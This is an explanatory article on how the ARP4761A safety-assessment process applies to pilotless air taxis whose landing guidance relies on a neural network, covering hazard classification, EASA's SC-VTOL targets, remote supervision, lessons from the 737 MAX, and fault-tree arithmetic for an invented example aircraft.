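# Safety assessment of pilotless air taxis with learned flight components under ARP4761

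## What ARP4761 asks for and what a learned flight component is

ARP4761 is a recommended practice for assessing the safety of civil aircraft. Manufacturers follow it to show an aviation authority that a new aircraft's failures are rare enough given the harm they could cause. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles and aircraft, issued the first version in December 1996. The current revision is *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), and the European standards body EUROCAE publishes its equivalent as ED-135. ARP4761A covers aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. It does not cover deliberate attacks or aircraft already in service, which SAE addresses in separate practices.

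Safety assessment under ARP4761 was developed for aircraft with a pilot at the controls and for equipment that works until it breaks. A pilotless air taxi doesn't meet the first condition. If a trained neural network does part of the flying, the aircraft doesn't meet the second either, because the network can give a wrong output when nothing in it is broken, and engineers cannot list its faults in advance as they would a pump's.

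### Air taxis without pilots

Electric air taxis, or eVTOLs (electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft), are small battery-powered aircraft that can use a pad in a city where there is no room for a runway. *Scientific assessment for urban air mobility* (Schuchardt, Andreeva-Mori and colleagues, 2026), a review that began as work for the UN's aviation agency, found designs that carry one to seven passengers, with ranges from 30 or 40 km up to 300 km. Some are multicopters, which fly on several rotors like a large drone. Others tilt their propellers to switch between lifting and cruising, or have separate propellers for each. The review reports a consensus that the first services will have a conventional pilot, and that authorities will take longer to certify remotely piloted and automated aircraft.

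Pilots sum up their job as aviate, navigate, communicate. The Californian company Wisk Aero claims in *Your Questions, Answered* that its aircraft can do all three on its own. To do so, the aircraft has to stay steady and on its route, detect other aircraft and obstacles, confirm that the landing pad is clear, and choose between carrying on, diverting and landing at once when something breaks or the weather worsens. Wisk adds that about 93% of pilot functions on an airliner are already automatic. The company doesn't explain how it counted them, and a share of functions is a poor guide anyway, because the few per cent that remain include keeping watch outside the aircraft and taking over when the automation fails.

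Supervisors on the ground do some of the work. At Wisk, each is meant to oversee several air taxis at once, acting as pilot-in command of them all, talking to air traffic control and, if necessary, diverting an aircraft or ordering it to land. But Wisk does not treat the radio link as safety-critical. If the link drops, the aircraft continues to its destination or an alternative site, so it must have everything it needs to finish the flight safely on board.

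The Chinese company EHang has the pilotless passenger programme that is furthest along. Its EH216-S has two seats and 16 propellers on eight arms, and it carried a passenger on a demonstration flight in Japan in November 2026 (ETV Bharat, *Japan*, 2026). According to EHang's *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026), the aircraft holds China's type, production and airworthiness certificates and is "now commercially operated". However, 吴 (2026) reported in August, in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, that EHang's centre in Hefei was in trial operation in July and had no approval to sell tickets to the public. EHang's chief executive blamed the delay on regulators' caution after a major accident in June involving a piloted light aircraft elsewhere in the industry. Regular paid flights were still behind expectations at the end of November, according to *EHang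 Aktie* (2026), an analysis for investors. The company counts nearly 100,000 flights by this family of aircraft, but the total does not separate flights with passengers from flights without.

Wisk is at an earlier stage. Its sixth-generation aircraft, the Gen 6, first flew in December 2025, and Archer Aviation completed its purchase of the company from Boeing on 1 December 2026, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026). Ryan's *Second Wisk Gen 6 Aircraft Begins Flight Testing* notes that the second Gen 6 took off vertically and hovered on its first flight, with the transition from hovering to flight on the wing still to come. Wisk opened a test pad at Hollister, California, in October 2026. Under the plans that the city filed for the pad, the Gen 6 is to work up from hover tests to harder manoeuvres until early 2028, according to AIN's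 *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026).

Wisk tells passengers that its aircraft "does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning". Its *How Autonomous Flight Works* describes three "logic-driven" flight computers that run in parallel and vote, so that the system can isolate a faulty one. This may change. In slides from 2023, Wisk (2023) listed a roadmap for certifying machine learning among the policies that it and Boeing wanted from the American authorities. Boeing's *Archer to Shape Physical AI Future of Aerospace and Defense* (2026) promises to combine Wisk's autonomy with ZEE, Archer's own AI model, but this business plan is not evidence that a network will steer an air taxi.

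It is harder to tell whether EHang's aircraft uses a learned model, because the features EHang describes could be built with or without one. EHang (2026) described the aircraft's Hong Kong demonstration as flight along "pre-programmed routes", and the company advertises several flight controllers that vote, plus a fail-safe system that selects either continued flight or an emergency landing.

### The example aircraft

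Neither programme offers a public case of a learned flight-critical function, so the following chapters use an invented one. The example is a pilotless four-seat air taxi that carries passengers between pads in one city. Each flight lasts 15 minutes and ends in a single landing. Conventional software flies the route. On the final descent, a camera films the ground, and a neural network uses each image to compute the landing pad's position relative to the aircraft. Conventional guidance software then steers towards that position. The manufacturer trains the network before delivery, and the network does not change in service. A supervisor on the ground can send the aircraft to another pad but cannot fly it by hand.

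Real designs may well do this differently. At Hollister, for instance, Wisk has mounted its own transceivers on the pad to test precise navigation in low or zero visibility, and AIN reports that Wisk also plans landings without GPS. Radio aids of that kind need equipment at every pad. Using a camera instead avoids this, but an onboard system must then interpret the images, and designers use a neural network for that.

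### The sequence of assessments

Under ARP4761A, the safety assessment proceeds from the whole aircraft down to its parts during design, then back up to the whole aircraft once the parts exist.

The process begins with a functional hazard assessment (FHA) of the aircraft. Engineers start with a list of the aircraft's functions, such as controlling its flight path or landing at the chosen place. For each function, in each phase of flight, they ask what would happen if it stopped or if it carried on but did the wrong thing. The answers are failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that results from one or more failures and affects the aircraft or its occupants, taking the operating conditions into account. For the example aircraft, one failure condition is a touchdown away from the pad with no warning to anyone. The engineers classify each condition by its worst credible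 effect, and the class sets a probability target, which is the highest average probability allowed for the condition. The next step uses the list of conditions with their classes and targets.

That step is the preliminary aircraft safety assessment. It also needs the designers' proposal for dividing the functions among systems such as propulsion, flight control and landing guidance. Many failure conditions involve several systems at once, and systems that look separate may share a power supply or a cable route, so the engineers work out what each system must contribute and which systems must be independent of one another. Each system's team receives these conclusions as requirements.

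The teams then repeat the hazard assessment one level down. The landing guidance team asks the same two questions about the functions assigned to its system. It might list "no pad position" and "wrong pad position, not detected" as separate failure conditions. The second is probably worse, because the aircraft would act on the wrong position.

In the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), engineers assess a proposed system architecture against those failure conditions. Their usual tool is the fault tree, a diagram that works back from one failure condition to the events that can cause it. Ganesh Pai, a safety engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes two uses of it in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). Engineers work down the tree to divide the system's probability target into budgets for its parts, and up the tree to confirm that the combined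 budgets meet the target. If they don't, the architecture has to change. The PSSA produces failure budgets, levels of development rigour and independence requirements for the people who build the hardware and software.

Engineers carry out the system safety assessment (SSA) after the system is built. Its inputs are the system as built, measured or predicted failure rates for its parts, test results, and records of how the developers worked. The engineers check the same failure conditions again, using evidence instead of budgets. A final aircraft safety assessment collects the results from all the systems and closes out the failure conditions listed in the first hazard assessment. The manufacturer presents this material to the authority.

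Three other analyses run alongside all of these steps to find common causes, meaning single events or conditions that can make several supposedly independent parts fail. Zonal safety analysis examines which parts sit next to each other in the airframe. Particular risk analysis covers outside threats such as a bird strike or a fire, and common mode analysis checks for the same design or manufacturing error in parts meant to back each other up.

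Safety assessment needs a design to assess, and the design process has its own practice, ARP4754B, which SAE published on the same day as ARP4761A. It covers planning, writing requirements, validation (are these the right requirements?) and verification (does the aircraft meet them?). The designers supply functions and architectures, the safety engineers return safety requirements, and they repeat this exchange several times. The best illustration in Balashova (2024), *Release of ARP4754B*, a consultant's guide to the changes, is a worked example that the two documents share, the wheel brakes of an imaginary aeroplane called the S18. An appendix to ARP4754B follows the brakes' development, and an appendix to ARP4761A follows their safety assessment.

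The 2023 revision, ARP4761A, added two analysis methods. In model-based safety analysis, engineers model the system and its failures, then use a computer to find which combinations of failures are dangerous. In cascading effects analysis, they trace how the effects of one failure spread through connected systems. The revision also moved the detailed procedure for assigning levels of rigour from ARP4754 to ARP4761A. It also provided a method for the preliminary aircraft safety assessment, which covers the whole aircraft. Developers were already expected to produce one under ARP4754A, published in 2010, but the 1996 ARP4761 had no method for it.

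ARP4754B now requires developers to plan how they will find and deal with "unintended behaviour", a broader term than the older text's "unintended function". This change matters more for learned components than any of those above. Balashova recommends testing for unintended behaviour outside the expected range of parameters, with noise on the data lines or with interruptions in the power supply. A network that wrongly reports a landing pad on a flat roof is an example of such behaviour, but noise on the data lines and power interruptions are unlikely to reveal it. Industry guidelines for machine learning were still being prepared when Pai published his paper.

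A manufacturer can use a process other than ARP4754, and SAE International itself allows that others may be equally effective. But the manufacturer then has to persuade the aviation authority that its process is as good, and few would want to do that while also seeking approval for a new kind of aircraft. Balashova goes a little far, though, in arguing that ARP4754 has become mandatory in effect because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it as an acceptable way to comply.

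### Severity classes, probability targets and assurance levels

Each step up in severity lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100 or more. The table gives the customary values for large aeroplanes, and the rules for air taxis differ in places.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Usual probability target, average per flight hour | Development assurance level (DAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
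| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a small number of occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; discomfort, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort or a little more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

A catastrophic failure condition may occur on average no more than once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition's severity class depends on the whole situation, not just on the equipment. Pai works through a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft when a camera picks up a "No Entry" sign. Loss of the warning counts as minor, in part because the pilots are also looking for the signs and the system is only an extra layer. That reasoning does not apply to an aircraft without pilots.

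The last column gives the development assurance level, or DAL, which grades how rigorously people must develop a function or an item. Unlike the column beside it, it contains no probability. At level A, for example, ARP4754B recommends that every requirement be verified independently of the people who did the implementation, but at level B it recommends this only for the safety requirements. The levels in the table are starting points. Where two independent items would both have to fail, the procedure permits a lower level for one or both.

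Hardware gets both a probability target and a DAL, while conventional software gets only a DAL, because the two fail differently. Bearings wear and solder joints crack, so some of a thousand identical pumps will fail in the next ten thousand hours. Engineers can't tell which ones, but they can count the failures and work out a rate. Software does not wear out. Every copy contains the same mistakes, and a given mistake causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. Once developers correct a mistake, the old failure count describes a program that no longer exists. For this reason, as Pai explains, the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and rely on a disciplined process that finds and removes mistakes. The DAL is a convention about how much effort goes into that process, and nobody can calculate from it how often a program will fail.

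### What a learned component is

A learned model is also software, but a learning algorithm constructs its rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. Pai writes the model as a function *f* from a space of inputs *X* to a space of outputs *Y*. For the example air taxi, *X* is every image the camera might deliver and *Y* is every position the pad might have. To train the model, the engineers collect images for which they know the true position. They run these images through a network whose internal numbers are at first arbitrary, measure the error in its answers, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. When the errors are small enough, they freeze the numbers and install the network.

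A network could in principle memorise its training images, so good answers on them prove little. It must also generalise, which means giving correct answers for images that were not in the training set. If *g* is the true relation between image and pad position, a perfect model would have *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. Real models fall short of this because the training images are only a sample and nobody knows what form *g* has. The size of this shortfall is the generalisation error. Engineers cannot calculate it exactly, but they can use theory to derive bounds that hold with a stated probability.

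All of this presupposes that somebody has said what *X* is. The operational design domain, or ODD, is that description, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the example it would name the pads, the heights and angles of approach, the light, the weather and the acceptable state of the camera lens. Pai stresses that a careful ODD also characterises how often the different inputs occur, and his definition of failure probability shows why:

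P(wrong answer) = Σ *e*(*x*) · *p*(*x*), summed over all *x* in *X*

Here *p*(*x*) is the relative frequency of input *x* in service, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the model gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The failure probability is the sum, over all the images the network gets wrong, of how often they occur in service. A frozen model gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the chance comes from the surroundings. Moving the same air taxi to a city with more snow changes its failure probability, even though the network stays the same.

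This also means that a frozen network is as deterministic as conventional flight software, including the decision software Wisk praises for its "deterministic outcomes". The difference is that an engineer can read a written rule in conventional software, trace it to a requirement, and correct it when it is wrong. In a network, some wrong answers are bound to remain, nobody knows in advance which, and a DAL alone doesn't specify how many are tolerable. Pai therefore expects authorities to require a numerical target for learned components as well as a DAL.

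That target applies to the whole learned component, which consists of the model, the hardware and software that run it, and the processing before and after it. In the warning system for "No Entry" signs, one stage prepares the video images, the network looks for a sign in each, and a last stage confirms the sign only if there are enough detections among twelve images. The component may still find a sign that the network misses in one image, so the error rates of the two can differ a good deal.

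Both that system and the example air taxi use learning for perception. The network interprets sensor data, and conventional software decides how to act on the result. A learned controller, which would compute motor commands directly from the aircraft's speed, attitude and position, is harder to assess. Engineers can count a perception network's errors on recorded images because each image of a pad has one right answer, which a surveyor can measure. But many different commands may be acceptable at a given moment in a gusty descent, and a bad one may only become apparent in the flight path some seconds later. The commands also determine which states the aircraft enters next, so *p*(*x*) depends on the controller, and recordings made with one controller are weak evidence of the states another will encounter. The example aircraft has this problem to some extent, because its guidance software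 follows the network's answer, so a position error from one image changes where the camera is when it takes the next.

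## Hazard assessment for an aircraft without a pilot

The functional hazard assessment (FHA) sets the targets for every later step of the safety assessment. If engineers put a failure condition one class too low, later design and testing will use the wrong target. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a 2024 proposal from NASA's Ames Research Center by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, notes that rigorous testing against the wrong requirements can still leave an aircraft unsafe. The risk of this mistake is especially high for pilotless aircraft, because the customary classes come from decades of flying with someone on board who could intervene.

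### The procedure

An FHA doesn't need drawings of the equipment, only a description of what the aircraft has to do. The engineers work in this order:

1. List the functions. They start with the functions any aircraft has, add those particular to this one, and break each down until its failure has a definite meaning. "Navigate" is too broad, but "determine where the pad is" will do.
2. Ask how each function could stop or go wrong, and whether the crew or another system would notice.
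3. Go through the flight phases. Losing the pad's position in cruise hardly matters, and losing it ten metres above the pad does.
4. Describe the effects on the aircraft, its occupants, the crew's workload and people on the ground.
5. Class the failure condition by its worst credible effect.
6. Justify the class by writing down what it assumes, for instance that the aircraft can still climb away.
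7. Set the probability target and the starting DAL that go with the class.

An undetected malfunction usually ends up in a higher severity class than a loss of the same function, because detection often matters more than the failure itself. A pilot who knows that the altimeter has stopped will use another instrument or look outside, but a pilot whose altimeter reads 50 metres too high has no reason to doubt it.

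The justification in step 6 is easy to neglect because it produces no number, but somebody must later prove each of its assumptions by analysis, test or flight trial. If the proof fails, the class and the target have to change, and possibly the design too.

Engineers repeat these steps several times. In October 2022, EUROCAE published ED-300, a worked example for air taxis that applies the aircraft-level FHA to a generic vertical take-off aircraft. A May 2026 revision, ED-300A, added the preliminary aircraft safety assessment. For this added assessment, the guidance recommends starting with easily obtained data and not delaying the work for one missing detail, according to EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026). Gaps become obvious as the analysis goes on, and engineers make a second pass to check the assumptions used to fill them.

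### NASA's trial assessment of an air taxi

*Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility (UAM)* (Wasson, Neogi and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest public account of the work. A team from NASA's Langley Research Center and two consultancies carried out part of an FHA and reported their false starts along with the results. They assumed an aircraft with six to eight independently controlled rotors, wings for forward flight, and room for five people. It would fly up to 50 nautical miles (93 km) across a large city with high-rises, cranes and other air traffic, in conditions ranging from a northern US winter to a southern summer. One of the five people would be a pilot, because the team expected pilotless services only at a later stage.

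Six people read more than twenty source documents and met several times before agreeing on four top-level functions: aviate, navigate, communicate and transport. They considered adding "mitigate", which an earlier NASA study of unmanned aircraft had used to group the monitoring and collision avoidance that a pilot would normally do. They left it out because their aircraft had a pilot, so a manufacturer of a pilotless aircraft has a good reason to include it.

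Below the top level, "navigate" splits into planning a path, estimating position and orientation, and monitoring the path. The team divided the flight into eight phases. Two are the transitions between hovering and flying on the wing, when the aircraft is least stable. Another is avoidance, which the team treated as its own phase because city airspace will be crowded.

The phases make a large difference. In the team's working table, a failure to climb when commanded receives five different classes:

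| Flight phase | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Lift to hover | The aircraft stays on the ground | No safety effect |
| Climb | The flight cannot continue | Minor |
| En route (climb or descent) | The aircraft cannot change level | Major |
| Avoidance (climb or descent) | Collision with traffic, a structure or the ground | Hazardous |
| Descent | The aircraft cannot break off the landing | Major |
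| Set-down | The aircraft cannot break off the landing | Catastrophic |

The last two effects are identical in the table, but their classes are two steps apart, probably because at set-down there is no height or time left to try anything else. The table has no column for recording such reasons. The team describe it as an unfinished working document, and some classes have question marks beside them, but it still shows why step 6 should have its own column.

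Loss of propulsion during a transition is rated catastrophic because the aircraft will probably fall. A helicopter pilot whose engine stops can land using the energy stored in the main rotor, but an air taxi's small rotors generally don't store enough, and gliding requires a wing and a clear place to land. In 2022 the industry had not agreed on a solution. Loss of radio contact en route is usually rated major, but the team raised it to hazardous because the procedures that make it tolerable elsewhere did not yet exist for city air traffic.

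Some difficulties came from the published guides, which differ on whether to use the term "hazard" or "failure condition". Some guides list states and events in the same column, which makes it hard to trace what leads to what. The team also had to decide what the assessment should cover. People standing on a landing pad are in danger from any aircraft that comes down on it, but keeping them off is the pad operator's job, so the team recorded it as a requirement for the operator. The team found missing functions by working through short, invented accident scenarios. New rows eventually stop appearing in the table, but the team acknowledges that the assessment is in theory never complete.

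The team classes each hazard by what could happen one event later, a rule that is open to question. In one of their scenarios, a pilot loses radio contact while a controller is helping them avoid another aircraft, makes a sensible manoeuvre based on incomplete information, and nearly collides with that aircraft. The team classes only the loss of separation as catastrophic, because several things had to happen between the radio failure and the near miss.

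Classing a failure as less severe than the one it causes is reasonable where someone might intervene between the two. But the team also do this for propulsion, where they class a wrongly computed motor command as hazardous and the resulting wrong rotor movement as catastrophic, even though nobody can intervene. ARP4761 classes a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and its occupants, so a wrong command that goes straight to the rotors is also catastrophic. In a pilotless aircraft, most failure chains leave nobody in a position to intervene.

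### The pilot's unwritten work

Many entries in the mitigation column of NASA's working table are pilot actions, such as "troubleshoot", "land and troubleshoot" and "declare emergency". For a pilotless aircraft, engineers have to delete each of these or replace it with a function the aircraft performs itself. Each replacement function then needs its own rows in the table, because it can also stop working or do the wrong thing.

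It is harder to account for the work pilots do that never appeared in a table because everyone took it for granted. For example, a pilot may see a maintenance worker walk onto the pad during final approach, smell burning before any sensor trips, or notice that a passenger has undone a seat belt to take a photograph. In one of the stories Wasson and colleagues use, passengers undo their seat belts and leave their seats, which shifts the balance of a small aircraft, and the pilot has to concentrate on keeping it stable. If there is no crew, somebody must decide whether "keep passengers seated" is a function of the aircraft, and what the aircraft does when they won't sit down.

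Mbaye and colleagues write that when a pilot flies into severe weather, investigators treat the decision as human error and look at training and qualification, but when an automated aircraft does so, the fault lies in the design. The FHA must therefore cover hazards that arise without any failure, from weather, traffic and the interaction of working parts. Severity also depends on where the aircraft is, because losing an unmanned aircraft over farmland is less severe than losing it over a city. A severity class that engineers assign for one area of operation may therefore be wrong for another.

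Their remedy is to give the experts three kinds of computer support. Language-processing software would search accident and incident reports for hazards the analysts had not thought of. NASA's open-source tool MIKA already does this with reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and from a voluntary reporting scheme. The analysts would then describe the aircraft's functions, and how they interact with people and surroundings, in a formal modelling language instead of free text. Finally, they would simulate the model across many combinations of failures and conditions, and repeat the simulations whenever the design changed.

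This is an untested concept. Mbaye and colleagues note that voluntary reports are incomplete and that a simulation still reflects its builder's assumptions. Incident databases also record the occasions when something went wrong or nearly did. A pilot who waits ten seconds for somebody to clear the pad doesn't file a report, so the data are probably thinnest on the routine work that a pilotless aircraft has to take over. Watching pilots work over many flights may be a better source.

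### The 737 MAX and assumptions about crew response

A hazard classification that relies on pilots can be wrong even when there are pilots on board. Boeing gave the 737 MAX flight-control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time. Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed the pilots would recognise the movement and counter it with the controls, the trim switches and, if necessary, the switches that cut off the trim motor.

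The NTSB examined this assumption in a safety recommendation report of September 2019. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A false reading from that sensor can also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and produce alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 had to make sense of several warnings at once while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

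Indonesia's investigators concluded in their final report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing's assumptions about the crew followed industry guidelines but were incorrect. They also linked those assumptions to the decision to accept a single sensor. In 2020, a US House committee reported that Boeing had contrary evidence from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic. The guidelines assumed a response time of four seconds.

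The mistake was to justify a lower hazard class with an assumption about what pilots would do. The lower class then made a design with one sensor look acceptable. A pilotless air taxi removes that assumption, but others can take its place. An engineer who writes "the guidance software will reject an implausible position" or "the supervisor will intervene" is making the same kind of claim, and the NTSB's criticism applies to it. A test of such a claim has to reproduce the cause of the failure with all its side effects, not just the one symptom that the mitigation should catch.

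### What a supervisor on the ground can be credited with

Manufacturers will want to use a remote supervisor, the obvious substitute for the pilot, to justify lower severity classes. In the functional hazard assessment (FHA), the supervisor should count as a mitigation only for failure conditions in which they can see the problem, have time to act, have a command that helps, and have a working radio link.

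On the example aircraft, the supervisor can order a diversion but cannot fly by hand. A diversion order is useful when fog is forming at the destination or a broken-down aircraft is blocking the pad, because the supervisor has minutes to act. It is of little use in the final descent. If the descent takes thirty seconds and the network's output goes wrong halfway down, the supervisor has fifteen seconds to notice a drift on a video image, work out that the drift is real and not an effect of the camera angle, and send the order. The aircraft needs part of those fifteen seconds to stop descending. The video may also come from the same camera whose images caused the network's error.

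Supervising several aircraft at once weakens the claim further. Fog over a city affects every aircraft there, so all of them may need the supervisor in the same few minutes. In an assessment that considers one aircraft at a time, the supervisor will appear to have attention to spare. Mbaye and colleagues say simulation should explore, among other things, the arrangement in which a few people oversee many aircraft, and should cover both the errors people make and the accidents they prevent.

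Wisk has decided not to treat its radio link as safety-critical. If the aircraft must be able to finish the flight with the link down, its engineers can't rely on a supervisor's command sent over the link when they classify a serious failure condition. The supervisor is then an extra layer of protection that the engineers leave out of their safety calculations, which seems the right approach for now.

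Supervision also introduces its own failure conditions. A supervisor may send a diversion order to the wrong aircraft, or order a landing at a pad that is already occupied. The functional hazard assessment needs to include these conditions even if it gives the supervisor no credit for mitigating others.

### Which targets apply to air taxis

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote separate rules for these aircraft because it had no certification specifications for them. EASA's *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024), usually called SC-VTOL, is now in its second issue. It covers aircraft with up to nine passenger seats and a take-off mass of up to 5,700 kg. EASA raised the mass limit from 3,175 kg in the first issue, partly to allow bigger batteries.

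SC-VTOL has two categories, Basic and Enhanced. After a failure, a Basic aircraft must be capable of a controlled emergency landing, which may damage it. An Enhanced aircraft must be capable of "continued safe flight and landing", which under EASA's definition means landing at a vertiport, a place intended for such aircraft. Any aircraft that carries paying passengers or flies over a congested area must be Enhanced, and the example air taxi does both.

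The special condition requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and major ones "remote". EASA gives the numerical targets in a companion document on means of compliance. For Enhanced aircraft, Grams luftfartsblogg's *Europe Sets High Safety Bar For UAM With eVTOL Certification Rules* (2019) gives a target of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failure conditions, the same as for commercial aircraft, and Wasson and colleagues likewise read the first issue of the special condition as requiring the safety level of an airliner.

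Besides the probability requirement, a catastrophic failure condition must not result from a single failure, however rare. Dubois mentioned this rule in *EASA issues special condition for new VTOL aircraft* when describing the Enhanced category of the first issue. The 2024 text states it without limiting it to either category. For Enhanced aircraft, EASA's *Easy Access Rules small category VCA*, which combines the special condition with the means of compliance, adds that the aircraft must be able to continue to a safe landing after any single failure or combination of failures not classed as catastrophic.

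Duplicating a part does not necessarily satisfy the rule. EUROCAE's *Guidance for Common mode analysis for lift* (2025), written for the rotors and motors of Enhanced aircraft, directs engineers applying the rule to consider common-cause failures, including errors that several units share. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, because three identical copies given the same image will make the same errors.

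EASA wrote SC-VTOL for an aircraft with a flight crew. It defines continued safe flight and landing as requiring no "exceptional piloting skill or strength". A crew of average skill should be able to land consistently, and warnings must reach the crew member responsible for acting on them. An Enhanced aircraft must remain flyable when its crew can't see through one of the windshield panels. The probability targets would carry over easily to a pilotless aircraft, but a manufacturer would have to agree with EASA on replacements for the crew requirements.

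The American position is less uniform. In 2022 Wasson and colleagues expected the FAA to approve the first designs case by case, and thought it might relax the targets slightly because air taxis are lighter than airliners and carry fewer people. The FAA set a precedent in AC 23.1309-1E, its guidance for small aeroplanes, from which the team took their severity classes. Its target for a catastrophic failure condition ranges from 10⁻⁶ for a light aeroplane with one piston engine to 10⁻⁹ for a commuter aircraft.

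The FAA initially set criteria case by case. The criteria it published in March 2024 for powered-lift aircraft (its term for this kind of design) apply only to Joby's JAS4-1, which carries a pilot and four passengers. They don't provide a ready-made basis for a pilotless aircraft. A relaxed target for a pilotless aircraft would also be hard to defend, because the argument from low weight and few seats doesn't account for people on the ground. The example therefore uses a target of 10⁻⁹.

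### Two rows for the example aircraft

In NASA's working table, the row for estimating position and orientation is blank. The example aircraft's landing network belongs there, and its function in the final descent is to determine where the pad is relative to the aircraft. The two most important entries would look like this:

| | Loss of pad position | Undetected wrong pad position |
|---|---|---|
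| Failure condition | Guidance has no valid pad position and registers this | Guidance has a wrong pad position and treats it as valid |
| Effect | The aircraft stops descending, climbs away and lands elsewhere by other means | The aircraft touches down partly or wholly off the pad |
| Class | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Target, per flight hour | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹, and not from a single failure |
| Starting DAL | B | A |
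| Assumptions to prove | The aircraft can climb away from any height; it can reach a vertiport where it can land without the network | None that lowers the class |

With a pilot on board, loss of the pad position might be only minor or major, because the pilot could land by looking out of the window. The example aircraft has to divert, but it needs the same camera and network to land at any other ordinary pad. If the lens is dirty or the processor has failed, it cannot land there either, and its battery is running down. The hazardous classification is therefore defensible only if the aircraft has another way to land.

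EASA's definition narrows the choice further, because an Enhanced aircraft must still reach a vertiport after any failure condition less severe than catastrophic. Landing in a park would not qualify. The manufacturer might equip one or two emergency vertiports in the city with radio aids, similar to those Wisk is testing at Hollister, and keep enough energy in reserve to reach them. Without such a provision, the failure condition in this row would be catastrophic. Losing the pad position when the aircraft also can't climb is catastrophic too, and needs its own row.

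Engineers must first define how large an undetected position error has to be to count as a failure condition. An error of a few centimetres has no effect. It becomes a failure condition when it exceeds the clearance between the landing gear and the edge of the pad, or the distance to the nearest person or parked aircraft. On a rooftop, landing with an error that large could kill everyone on board and people below.

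Wasson and colleagues describe a similar scenario. Bad weather forces a diversion, the new instructions are unclear about which of two pads to use, and the pilot picks the wrong one and hits equipment. Maintenance workers nearby escape by luck. A draft row in the working table classes a controlled flight onto the wrong pad as catastrophic. It includes a note that this is not a direct consequence of the original failure, and a suggestion that the crew confirm the assigned pad with the ground during the descent. In the example aircraft, however, it is a direct consequence, because guidance steers to the position it receives, no pilot compares that position with the view outside, and the supervisor has too little time. Confirming the name of the pad would not help, because the aircraft has the right pad but the wrong coordinates.

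No single failure may lead to a catastrophic outcome, and the example design breaks this rule because one wrong answer from one network is enough to cause the accident. SC-VTOL also requires equipment whose improper functioning would be hazardous to perform its intended function throughout the conditions for which the aircraft is certified. A network that misplaces the pad in ordinary evening light doesn't meet this requirement, even though a manufacturer could argue that nothing has failed because the camera, processor and software are all working as built. The aircraft therefore needs an independent check on the pad position, regardless of how often the network is wrong. Each time the check rejects a position, the aircraft is left without one, so it will depend more often on its other way to land.

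## Building the fault tree and dividing the probability target

The hazard assessment identified two failure conditions for the example aircraft's landing guidance and set a probability target for each. In the PSSA, engineers use fault trees to divide those targets among the parts of a proposed design. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on assumptions about independence that even specialists get wrong.

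### Gates, basic events and cut sets

Engineers put the failure condition at the top of the page, call it the top event, and ask what could directly cause it. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one is enough, and with an AND gate if all have to happen together. Then they ask the same question about each cause. They stop at basic events, for which they have failure data. If they lack the data or the knowledge to continue, they draw a diamond and call it an undeveloped event.

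If we leave aside the network's own errors, guidance on the example aircraft loses the pad position if the camera fails, the landing computer fails, or both of the batteries that power them fail. The fault tree for this loss is an OR gate with three inputs, the third of which is an AND gate whose inputs are the two battery failures.

For a part that fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of failure during an exposure time *t* is

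Q = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The approximation is good when λt is well below 0.1. The table applies it to a 15-minute flight. The sensor and battery rates come from *Reliability and Safety Assessment of Urban Air Mobility Concept Vehicles* (Justin, Patel and colleagues, 2021), a study of six air-taxi designs by Georgia Tech and Ohio State University for NASA. The computer's rate is an average for control boards from *Battery-Electric Powertrain System Design for the HorizonUAM Multirotor Air Taxi Concept* (Jäger, Bertram and colleagues, 2023), a German Aerospace Center paper that cites a reliability handbook for the figure.

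| Event | Rate per hour | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Camera fails | 1.76 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Landing computer fails | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One battery fails | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both batteries fail | | 6.4 × 10⁻¹² |

The last row is the square of the row above, because an AND gate multiplies the probabilities of independent events. An OR gate adds them. The exact probability that at least one of two independent events happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)·P(B), but for the camera and the computer the last term is about 10⁻¹⁴, so engineers leave it out. This rare-event approximation makes the answer slightly too high, which is the safe direction. It doesn't work for common events, because two weather conditions with a probability of 0.6 each would add up to 1.2.

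The total is 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. Four such flights take an hour, so the rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, 14 times the target of 10⁻⁷ for this condition.

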